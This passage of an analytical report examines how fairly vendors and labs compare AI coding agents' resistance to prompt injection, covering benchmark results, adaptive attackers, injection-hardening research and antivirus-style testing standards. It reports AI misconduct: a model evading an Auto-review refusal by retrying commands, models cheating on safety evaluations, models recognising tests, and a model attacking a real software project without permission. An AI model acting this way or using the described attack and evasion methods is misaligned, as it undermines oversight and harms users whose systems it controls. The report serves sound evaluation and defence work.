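The conditions were not identical for all vendors. In July, Gray Swan tested Claude models without extra safeguards but tested rivals through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would have favoured the rivals, so they can't explain Claude's lead. Anthropic also warned in July that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result wasn't comparable, because competition participants had developed some of the attacks on that model. In September it left out every model that had been a target in the competitions. This makes the comparison fairer, but customers who still use one of those models won't find it in the table.

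OpenAI has an internal copy of the competition's scenarios. In one experiment using it, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI says it trained GPT-Red on different scenarios and goals, so this isn't evidence that it tuned its models to the benchmark. But the scenarios are not secret from the vendors whose models Gray Swan ranks.

With 28 scenarios, only large gaps are reliable. Precision is worst if each model's failures all fall in a few scenarios. In that case, the 18-point gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is larger than its margin of error of about 16 points, but the 14.5-point gap between Opus 5 and Muse Spark is slightly smaller than its margin. In September, the 3.7-point gap between Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra was well within the worst-case margin of about 11 points.

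The averages also don't show where a model is weak. Fable 5.1's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% for tasks on a computer's screen, 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools.

These are both companies' previous models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. PromptArmor's leaderboard doesn't show the same Claude lead, because its results for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 are too close to separate.

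### The same model and a stronger attacker

The shared benchmark replays fixed attacks. For coding agents, Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by practising on earlier Claude models. It gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. These are the results for Opus 5 with thinking switched on, before Anthropic added the probes that scan incoming text for injected instructions:

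| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|
| July card | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| September card, earlier attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| September card, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |

The first increase probably has little to do with Opus 5 itself, because in September a cybersecurity classifier sent 57% of the requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The second increase came from a version of Shade that Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. With the probes switched on, the stronger attacker's rate fell to 18.21%.

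Anthropic calls this a stress test, not a forecast, because the attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked. Real attackers rarely know a customer's set-up so well, and 200 attempts might attract attention, so there is good reason not to expect a 91% hijack rate in practice. But the stronger attacker also reversed the ranking of the two models. Opus 5 was more secure than Fable 5.1 against the earlier version of Shade (2.68% compared with 9.26%) and less secure against the stronger one (90.93% compared with 56.87%). All the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came from requests that the older model answered.

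A small mistake in a test can affect the result as much as the attacker does. Gray Swan found that the runs it had labelled "without thinking" for Claude 5 models had thinking switched on, because a default had changed. After the correction, Opus 5's rate without thinking in the computer-use test rose from 0.39% to 3.57%. The later test also allowed requests to go to the older model, so the two figures aren't perfectly comparable. Anthropic published the correction, but nobody outside the two companies could easily have found the error from the July card.

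### The Trajectory Labs test

In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison, which it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, of its own coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent has a setting in which software, instead of the user, decides whether to allow risky actions. In Claude Code this is auto mode, which scans incoming text for injected instructions and checks outgoing actions. In Codex it is Auto-review, which uses a second model to check certain commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox.

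Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking private data or sending money to a fraudster. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review.

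| Condition | Claude Code | Codex | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 72, ten runs each | 72, ten runs each | Yes |
| Browser integration | Built by Trajectory Labs | The same | Yes |
| Vendor's own browser safeguards | Not tested | Not tested | Yes |
| Software | Latest public version on 17 July | Latest public version on 17 July | Yes |
| Reasoning effort | High | Maximum | No |
| Permission system | Auto mode | Auto-review | No |
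| Model used to develop the attacks | Claude Opus 4.7 | None from OpenAI | No |
| Newer permission system before publication | None mentioned | New Auto-review a week earlier, not tested | No |

Anthropic says it ran GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort to test it with its highest level of reasoning. That setting may not have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, because more reasoning doesn't always make a model harder to hijack. For Opus 4.8, thinking cut the success rate of Shade's coding attacks from 17.44% to 7.03%, but in the browser test the rate was higher with thinking (31.5%) than without (17.8%). Maximum effort may also have weakened Auto-review. In a separate OpenAI test at that setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around an Auto-review refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. Trajectory Labs could have settled whether the effort setting mattered by running both models at several levels.

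Auto mode and Auto-review are a reasonable pair to compare, since each is its vendor's middle option between asking the user and allowing everything. But they guard different things. Auto-review checks commands that leave the sandbox, so an attack that takes place entirely inside a web page may never trigger it. If so, the result reflects a real gap in Codex's protection, but only for customers who give it a browser the way the test did. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own browser extensions have safeguards that the test left out.

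The new version of Auto-review could have done better or worse. Anthropic fairly acknowledged that it might change the results, but did so in a footnote at the end of a long article, while auto mode's zero was a headline finding.

### Whom the older Claude model favours

Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. It optimised the attacks against Opus 4.7, which was not one of the models in the results, so none of those models faced attacks that had been developed on it.

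This may well have put Claude at a disadvantage, because attacks often transfer between models from the same developer, and new Claude models may share weaknesses with Opus 4.7. Codex never faced an attack designed for an OpenAI model. A real attacker trying to hijack Codex would practise on it, and might succeed more than 5.83% of the time.

The opposite is also plausible. Anthropic had time to study how attackers beat Opus 4.7 and to train its successors against similar attacks. It could have done this without seeing the 72 scenarios, because attacks optimised on the same model probably exploit the same weaknesses. OpenAI had less reason to train against attacks that beat Opus 4.7.

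Without the permission systems, when the agents could act without any approval, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% on average against the new Claude models. Attacks optimised on Opus 4.7 therefore almost never worked on its successors. This is some evidence against the idea that shared weaknesses put Claude at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show why the attacks failed. The new models may resist attacks in general, or Anthropic may have fixed the particular weaknesses of Opus 4.7.

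Anthropic's own browser test suggests that the commissioned attacks were fairly easy for Claude to resist. Opus 5 without safeguards failed in 3.70% of attempts in Anthropic's test, around forty times the 0.09% average in the Trajectory Labs test. A second set of attacks, optimised on an older OpenAI model, would have shown how much of the difference between the agents depended on optimising the first set on Opus 4.7.

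Anthropic also chose to commission the test and publish it. A vendor that commissions several comparisons and publishes only the ones it wins can mislead buyers even if each test is honest. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this. The article leaves out how many of the users' tasks each agent completed, so a reader can't check whether one was safer partly because it did less. It also includes no response from OpenAI.

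Simon Willison welcomed auto mode as an improvement on constant approval prompts but asked for more independent confirmation (Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

### What zero out of 720 can show

If no attack succeeds in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is the rate p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

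As on FrontierBreach, the number of independent runs depends on how closely repeated runs of a scenario agree. The same correction, applied to 72 scenarios with ten runs each, gives these limits:

| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

We can't tell from a zero which row is right, because runs that all end the same way don't show how much they would otherwise vary. The clean results from three Claude models don't help, since all three faced the same 72 scenarios. The highest limit is therefore the safest to quote, and it is not far below Codex's measured 5.83%.

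The two agents may still have differed in security. Codex's 42 failures must have come from at least five scenarios, because each scenario had only ten runs. If the agents were equally secure, any scenario in which only one of them failed would be equally likely to count against either. With five such scenarios, all five would count against the same agent about 6% of the time by chance, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With six, the figure would be about 3%. Trajectory Labs' results for each scenario would show how many there were.

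The evidence is much stronger for the models without their permission systems. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 137 times, and those failures must have come from at least 14 scenarios, so luck is not a plausible explanation. For attacks of this kind, the new Claude models were clearly harder to hijack than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The zero is weak evidence that auto mode works. If the 0.09% is an average over three models with 720 runs each, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 runs, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by about 69%, from 19.03% to 5.83%, which is better evidence that a permission system works, even though Codex did worse overall.

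Anthropic's article also reports harder tests of auto mode. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it, both lower rates than a tired user would manage.

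Press coverage tended to lead with the zero result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* similarly reported no successful attacks in Anthropic's own browser test, and explained that this result applied only with auto mode on. That test had 129 scenarios, so by the same calculation the true rate of successful attacks could be as high as 2.3%.

### How a zero and an 80% can both be true

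In late August, less than three weeks after Anthropic published its results, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that he could make Claude Code run an attacker's program. He used Opus 5 in auto mode and tried three variants of his attack five times each. Between 60% and 80% of the runs succeeded, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Willison (2026) points out in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few runs Claude noticed the problem and tried a command that would have stopped the program, but auto mode blocked it.

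Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Rehberger described the results as representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. Yet even 15% is well above the highest rate compatible with the Trajectory Labs test, so small samples can't explain the difference.

The two figures measure different things. Trajectory Labs averaged results over 72 scenarios, using attacks it had developed on an older model. Rehberger measured the success rate of one attack he had designed for the finished product. An attacker needs only one method that works and can reuse it, while an average also counts the methods that fail. Suppose one in every hundred possible attacks almost always works and the rest fail. A tester who picked 72 attacks at random would miss all the working ones about half the time (0.99^72 is 0.48) and could honestly report a success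 rate of zero.

Trajectory Labs also tested only indirect prompt injection, not a random sample of everything an attacker might try. Willison later agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack wasn't a classic case of this, because the agent never followed instructions from the attacker. It took steps that each looked reasonable in an environment the attacker had prepared. A perfect score on prompt injection therefore wouldn't rule out Rehberger's result. The distinction doesn't matter to the customer, because an attacker's program runs on their computer either way.

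Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was as designed. By his account, the company described auto mode as a convenience that relies on a "best-effort classifier" and doesn't guarantee security. The August article also said that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and it recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. But the same article presented the zero as a reason to make auto mode the default, and in October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps. Rehberger and Willison both recommend running coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, so that a successful attack can do less damage.

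Earlier, in July, the AI Now Institute (a research organisation critical of the AI industry) reported an attack that worked on both vendors' coding agents when a user asked them to check someone else's software for security problems. It worked on Claude Code in auto mode with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex in Auto-review with GPT-5.5. The researchers developed the attack on Sonnet 4.6 and did not change it for the other models.

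Sonnet 5 was also one of the three models with a clean result in the Trajectory Labs test. The AI Now researchers used slightly older versions of Claude Code, so a later update could have made a difference, but the simpler explanation is that the two tests used different attacks.

The institute said it had repeated the attack successfully many times, but it gave no success rate, so its finding can't show which agent was more secure. It told both companies about the attack, although neither accepts attacks of that kind as security reports. Rehberger attacked only Claude Code, so his experiment can't be used to rank the agents either.

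## Experiments on agents tuned to known attacks

Vendors rarely publish the attacks they trained an agent on, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good score would carry over to new attacks. Researchers who retrain a model themselves can measure this. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so in *PIPETTE*, using RL-Hammer and PISmith, two published tools that write prompt injections automatically. Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model at least once on 69% of the tasks and yielded 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer did so on 33% and yielded 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with attacks that neither had seen.

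### A larger collection and a weaker defence

The test used 40 tasks from AgentDojo, and the practice tasks came from another benchmark. One of the three attacks was a fixed set of messages that imitate the hidden markers that separate speakers in a chat. The other two were adaptive searches, in which another model could rewrite an injection about 250 times.

He and colleagues also ran the experiment on a Llama model and retrained both models in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and earns a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to copy recorded correct actions. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks worked.

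| Model and retraining method | Retrained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Retrained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 (25.0%) | 11 (27.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 (15.0%) | 8 (20.0%) |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but only the first difference is large. That difference is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 21 points if the two results are independent. The margin may be narrower because both copies faced the same tasks. The other differences amount to one or two tasks. If the choice of collection made no difference, at least three of the four rows would still favour RL-Hammer about 31% of the time. For Llama, the two collections were almost the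 same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those rows are a poor test of the effect of size. The results support the researchers' cautious conclusion that more successful attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but they don't show that a larger collection does harm.

The percentages don't estimate how often hijacks would succeed on ordinary tasks either. He and colleagues chose these 40 tasks because simple fixed attacks had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen3-4B on every one of them.

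They think this happened because the tools collected many rewordings of a few techniques. A tool is rewarded when an attack works, so once it finds a successful trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, training does little to push it toward others. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

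To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe the technique behind each successful attack and reduced the descriptions to 32 basic techniques. Another model then scored, from 0 to 1, how fully those techniques explained the chat-marker attacks used in the test. If a tool kept finding new techniques, the score should have risen as its collection grew. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the first 50 of 250 training steps. These results fit the explanation, but nobody has checked the model's scores against human judgement, and He and colleagues don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

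Zorz (2026) writes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that when a vendor says it tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, buyers can fairly ask how many were really the same attack. Vendors' answers can't yet be compared because, according to *AutoPI* (2026), earlier work provided no fixed, shared classification of injection techniques.

Some of the retrained models were also much less useful. After supervised fine-tuning on either tool's attacks, Llama completed about 16% of harmless tasks, down from 40%. Its hijack rates may therefore be fairly low partly because it does less overall.

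### Known attacks and new ones

Earlier tests had already shown that an agent can resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. In the US government's January 2025 evaluation, the tested version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more resistant to known attacks than its predecessor, but new attacks raised the attack success rate from 11% to 81%. CAISI had developed the new attacks on tasks in a simulated office workspace, and they also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments.

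*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. For PIGuard, a filter, the adaptive attacks succeeded 71% of the time. On a subset of scenarios where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, the human participants between them succeeded in every scenario.

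These figures are for a determined attacker with plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. They warn against using the results to compare defences, because the benchmarks differed. They also accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers.

Later results depend just as heavily on the attacker. In tests by He and colleagues, a search method taken from Nasr and colleagues' work hijacked a version of Meta-SecAlign built on Llama-3.1-8B on only 5 of the 40 tasks. But the same search hijacked the unprotected model on only 7, so the low figure is weak evidence about the defence. The model writing the attacks was very small, with 4 billion parameters. Gray Swan's automated attacker, by contrast, became far more successful against Claude Opus 5 after further training. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026)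 still considered defences insufficiently tested against adaptive attacks.

### Hardening that carries over

Training on known attacks can nevertheless protect an agent against new ones. He and colleagues built a tool, PIPETTE, which gives the attacking model an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique that earlier ones don't explain. On Qwen3-4B it collected 8,299 attacks, more than either of the other tools, and the copies retrained on them did best. Their worst-case hijack rate was 20.0% after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after supervised fine-tuning. On Llama the rates were 10.0% and 5.0%. The larger number of attacks evidently did not make training less effective when the attacks were more varied, although the tools also differed in how they sampled attacks.

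The complete PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the text it has just read contains instructions and whether its next action serves the user's request. The table shows the results against the stronger of the two adaptive searches.

| Model | Hijacked tasks, unprotected | Hijacked tasks, PIPETTE | Harmless tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% | 40.2%, 41.2% |
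| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% | 93.8%, 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% | 50.5%, 49.5% |

The agents therefore became much harder to hijack and still finished about as many tasks when no attack was present. Under attack, Qwen3.6-27B finished 90.0% of its tasks, down from 97.5%. None of the test tasks had appeared in training, but the two benchmarks share some tools and some similar attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account.

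The adaptive searches used general instructions that weren't tailored to how PIPETTE works. Nasr and colleagues' standard is an attacker who studies the defence and designs an attack around it, and PIPETTE hasn't yet been tested against one. The 96% success rate against Meta-SecAlign is a good reason to expect attacks on PIPETTE to succeed more often when it is.

Apollo Research's test of Claude Code's auto mode gives similar evidence from a commercial product. During a two-week pilot, Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the auto mode classifier. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the classifier again, including on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. By Anthropic's account, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those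 it had previously caught.

The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers the shared and held-out attacks together, and Anthropic gives no separate rates. But if the classifier had also missed 12% of the held-out attacks at first, the two changes would bring that rate to about 8%:

0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% = 7.8%

That is close to the combined figure, so the held-out gap was probably small. This may be partly because knowing whether a repository is public helps against any attack that tries to leak data there, however the attacker words it. But the same company wrote both sets of attacks, so the held-out ones may resemble the shared ones more than an outsider's attacks would. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the improved classifier blocked more harmless actions.

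### Entering many versions and keeping the best

A vendor can also raise its score without training on the test. Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks chatbots by showing users two anonymous answers to their question and asking which is better. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

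Scores vary by chance, so the best of many is usually too high. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so the standard error was about 10. If a developer entered 27 identical copies with errors of that size, the best would score about 20 points too high on average.

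Real versions also differ in quality, so choosing the best can find a model that users truly prefer. Two versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them. Choosing the best version is reasonable product development, but the ranking becomes unfair when a developer that tried one version competes against one that tried 27 and readers don't know this.

LMArena replied that developers were free to submit more models, and that one developer's choice to run more tests didn't mean the others were treated unfairly. This reply addresses the charge of unequal rules better than the charge of hidden results. Singh and colleagues also believe that only some developers knew about private testing. Many of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

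The version of Llama 4 Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard also differed from the one Meta released, because Meta had submitted an experimental version optimised for conversation. LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Meta said it experiments with all kinds of custom variants. As with Qihoo's antivirus software, the published score belonged to a configuration that customers didn't have.

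Training on the Arena's questions raises scores too. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model for the same number of steps but varied the share of Arena data. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a Llama model on 500 Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. They see this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena, although practice at answering users' questions might also improve conversation without adding knowledge. Still, the Arena's questions are easier to prepare for than those on a constantly changing test should be, because some of them repeat. Of the questions Singh and colleagues received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

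A vendor of AI agents could use the same selection strategy on a secret security test without seeing the attacks, because the strategy requires only the scores.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests. An AI model, however, can recognise a test, or break the test's rules to get a better result, even if its vendor didn't intend it to.

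In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported rule-breaking in its cybersecurity tests, which require a model to find a hidden string by hacking a simulated system. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models that searched the internet for solutions or attacked the machine running the test. All five models sometimes tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI suggests that training methods strongly affect this behaviour, so a vendor can be partly responsible even if it never tuned the model to the test.

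AISI reviews transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published results. Those results come from tests of ability, but cheating could also distort a security comparison, because an agent that found the expected answers in the test's files would seem more useful than it is.

Recognising a test is harder to correct for, because a model that recognises one may behave differently without breaking any rule. Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that models could tell AISI's tests from real use when prompted to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered, without being prompted, that it might be in a test.

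In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project without permission. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, which AISI published in October, examines why the model did this. Anthropic tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulated copy of the scenario, and both took harmful actions less often. This may be because they are better behaved in general or because they suspected a test. Counting only the runs in which a model doesn't mention a test doesn't settle the question, because a model can suspect one without saying so.

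These studies examined what models do on their own initiative, not whether an attacker can hijack them. In a hijacking test, an agent's recognition that it is being tested could change the score in either direction. An agent that suspects an inbox is simulated might trust its emails less and resist more attacks than it would in real use. It might also obey a harmful instruction because it assumes that nobody will get hurt.

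If a vendor has tuned its agent to known attacks, new attacks should succeed more often than known ones in the same simulated inbox. If the agent is reacting to the test itself, the success rate of the same attacks should change when testers make the inbox look more realistic.

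## Test protocols that make comparison fair and targeting costly

Testers can't stop vendors from studying a test, but they can design it so that the easiest way to improve an agent's score is to make the agent more secure. The antivirus industry has written rules with a similar aim.

### AMTSO's rules for testers and vendors

AMTSO, the standards body for antivirus testing, adopted its testing standard in 2018. A revised version, the *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), sets out testers' and vendors' obligations to each other before, during and after a public test.

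Between two months and five business days before the test starts, the tester notifies every vendor whose product it may include. It also provides a test plan that covers the types of attack, the product versions and settings, the scoring and the source of the samples. The plan should give enough detail for vendors to judge whether the samples are relevant, but not enough for them to influence the results.

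Each vendor can then become a "participant" at no extra charge. Participants must disclose any important difference between the tested product and the one customers get, and any feature that would distort the test. The standard's examples include a feature that treats files differently because of names that testers use, as Tencent's whitelist did. In return, participants may check how the tester configured their product and comment on the results on AMTSO's website. A configuration check might have prevented the dispute between CrowdStrike and NSS Labs.

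Vendors that decline to participate can't block the test. They can ask to be left out, but the tester only has to agree if its plan offered that option. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists eight vendors in one test, only two of which were participants.

During the test, vendors may release ordinary updates but not changes meant to affect the result. If a product's detection rate suddenly falls from 90% to zero, the tester must try to find the cause with the vendor before calling the product defective.

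The standard is weaker on disputes. Testers don't have to offer a dispute process, and those that do may restrict it to participants or even to clients who pay for consultancy. But they must state their policy in the test plan and disclose in the results if some vendors had no access to the process. They must also disclose in the published results how they obtained the products, who funded the test and what other services they sell to vendors.

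These rules cover procedure, and AMTSO says they don't ensure accurate results. A tester could follow all of them and still use attacks that are too easy. Only two of the 15 people in the working group for this version came from testing labs, and most of the others worked for vendors.

### Testing products that protect agents

In June 2026 AMTSO released a draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), for newer products such as filters that check an agent's tool calls. It invited comments from members and non-members until 20 July (AMTSO, 2026) and adopted the guidelines on 2 September, according to its *Documents* page. The June draft covers several problems that antivirus testers didn't have.

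An AI model may refuse a malicious instruction without any help from the security product. Under the draft, an attack therefore normally counts only if it can cause harm with the product switched off, and testers should report the model's refusals separately and give the product no credit for them. Suppose a tester runs 100 attacks and the unprotected agent refuses 40. If 12 of the other 60 succeed with the product switched on, the product has stopped 48 out of 60 attacks (80%), not 88 out of 100.

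A single baseline run isn't enough, because it can make a product look more protective than it is. Suppose every attack succeeds half the time against the unprotected agent, and the tester keeps only the attacks that succeeded in one baseline run. If the tester repeats them with a product that does nothing, about half will fail, and the product will seem to provide 50% protection. The draft recommends repeated runs and a baseline both before and after the test. The tester can avoid the error by repeating the baseline as often as the test and comparing the two success rates.

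Vendors may supply attacks for the test. The draft says that testers should report where attacks came from and that no single vendor's attacks should have disproportionate weight, but it sets no maximum. A fixed limit, such as 10% of test cases per vendor, would be easier to check.

Testers should also include legitimate work that looks risky, such as an authorised bulk export of data, and report false alarms separately from attack results. Detecting an attack only after the agent has sent the data doesn't count as prevention.

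### When the agent itself is the product

The draft excludes a model's own resistance to jailbreaks, and none of its 14 listed contributors works for a major developer of AI models. Testers would have to change several of the draft's rules to compare agents from different vendors.

Refusals by the model would count in full, because the customer is buying the model as part of the agent. Similarly, according to AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Test Methodology*, the lab leaves the browser's own phishing protection on when it tests browsers, but switches it off where possible when it tests security products.

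The baseline also has to change, because nobody can switch off what a model has learned in training. Testers could use a simple program that obeys every instruction it reads, since keeping only the attacks that work on one vendor's agent would bias the test against that vendor. If the program can send the stolen file to the attacker, the scenario's tools and permissions make the harm possible. This doesn't show that the attack text would work on a real agent, so testers still need skilled attackers.

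Testers can compare security products by keeping the agent the same and changing only the protection, but to compare different agents they need a rule for matching the agents' settings.

### Who is applying such rules

The American lab SecureIQLab designed its 2026 test of AI firewalls, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, to comply with AMTSO's standard. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) describes 32 scenarios, eight of which check for false alarms. The lab runs each test case several times using vendors' recommended default settings. Vendors have two weeks to dispute their results, and SecureIQLab applies any correction it accepts to every vendor.

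Blocking and logging an attack earns full marks, blocking it without logging earns 75%, and logging it without blocking earns 25%. A product that logs every attack and blocks none would score 25%, the same as one that blocks and logs a quarter of attacks and misses the rest. A buyer worried about deleted files would be better off with the second product.

Vendors have until the end of the dispute phase to ask to withdraw, and by then they have seen their results. SecureIQLab accepts only three reasons, but one of them is its own judgement that publication would not serve the public interest. The report would then list the product as "Tested, not published", so buyers would at least know that a result exists. The lab funds the test itself but sells vendors the right to use the results in their marketing, so it earns more when vendors have good results to advertise.

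NSS Labs, which closed in 2020, relaunched in July 2025 after its founder bought some of its assets (NSS Labs (2025)). In April 2026 it published a method for testing similar protection products. NSS Labs (2026) says that vendors won't see all the test cases in advance and that it doesn't aim to declare a single winner. It tests each product against the features its vendor documents publicly. This is fair to specialised products, but it makes comparison harder, because a vendor that documents fewer features faces fewer tests. Leaving a blank in the results table for each untested feature would make this visible to buyers.

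Vendors also helped to shape the method, which NSS Labs says it worked on with the "major players" in the market. Knowles (2026) reports in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* that F5, AWS and Microsoft supported an earlier white paper on how to test such products. F5 sells one of the 18 products that SecureIQLab considered testing. Vendors' advice is useful because they know where their products can fail, but they may also steer a test towards what their products do well.

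The US AI Agent Standards Initiative could set rules for comparing agents themselves, since that is one purpose of its security evaluations. NIST says data from attack competitions such as Gray Swan's can improve future evaluations. These data would help testers write test cases, but testers would also need rules for settings, attackers' effort and disputes.

AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), requires testing the agent itself. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) says the evaluation combines an audit with attacks from a library of more than 5,000 scenarios. A certificate lasts 12 months, provided the agent passes new technical tests every quarter. The certificate shows that an agent met the standard, but not whether a rival agent is harder to hijack.

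AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and arranges insurance priced according to the standard. The security expert Lenny Zeltser has compared this to credit rating, where the companies being rated pay the agencies. AIUC's founders reply that they have "skin in the game", because claims against insured agents reduce the company's earnings. Credit rating agencies lack that incentive. But according to Mindgard, a partner insurer pays the claims, while AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on losses. AIUC could still profit from lenient certification if that sold enough extra policies. Hijacks that nobody notices also don't reduce its earnings, because they lead to no claims.

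Mindgard has its own interest, since it sells a testing platform to companies preparing for the certificate. According to VentureBeat's *Former Anthropic exec raises $15M to insure AI agents*, AIUC's investors include Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. AIUC would need to prominently disclose his investment if it compared Anthropic's agents with competitors' agents.

### Buying the agents and choosing the settings

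A fair comparison of agents could combine the best of these rules with lessons from crash tests and attack competitions. The tester would buy ordinary subscriptions under names that vendors can't connect with the test, as IIHS buys cars from dealers. Otherwise a vendor could supply what AMTSO calls a "golden sample", a version built to do well in tests. Before publication, the tester would let each vendor check the configuration and point out mistakes.

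Testers have trouble staying anonymous when an agent runs on its vendor's servers. An account that sends thousands of attacks looks suspicious, and the vendor may suspend it or work out who owns it. Spreading the attacks over many accounts helps, but it costs more and takes longer.

The tester would also record the version of each product's model, harness and safeguards, and test all the products over the same few weeks. It can run some control cases at the beginning and end to detect unannounced updates. If a vendor replaces its model halfway through, the tester has to start again with that product. Even if nothing changes during testing, the results may soon describe versions that customers no longer have.

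Testers should test each product with both its default settings and hardened ones, since customers use both, although this roughly doubles the cost. The hardened settings should come from the vendor's public instructions, dated before the test was announced, so that the vendor can't invent settings just for the test.

### Giving every product the same attackers

In Gray Swan's competition, attackers chose which models to spend time on, and Trajectory Labs developed its attacks only on a Claude model. A fairer test would give each product in each configuration the same number of hours from the same attackers, the same computing budget and the same number of scored attempts. The order of products should vary between attackers, because attackers learn during the test and would otherwise be most experienced when they reach the last product. The tester should also try the attacks that worked on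 one product against all the others.

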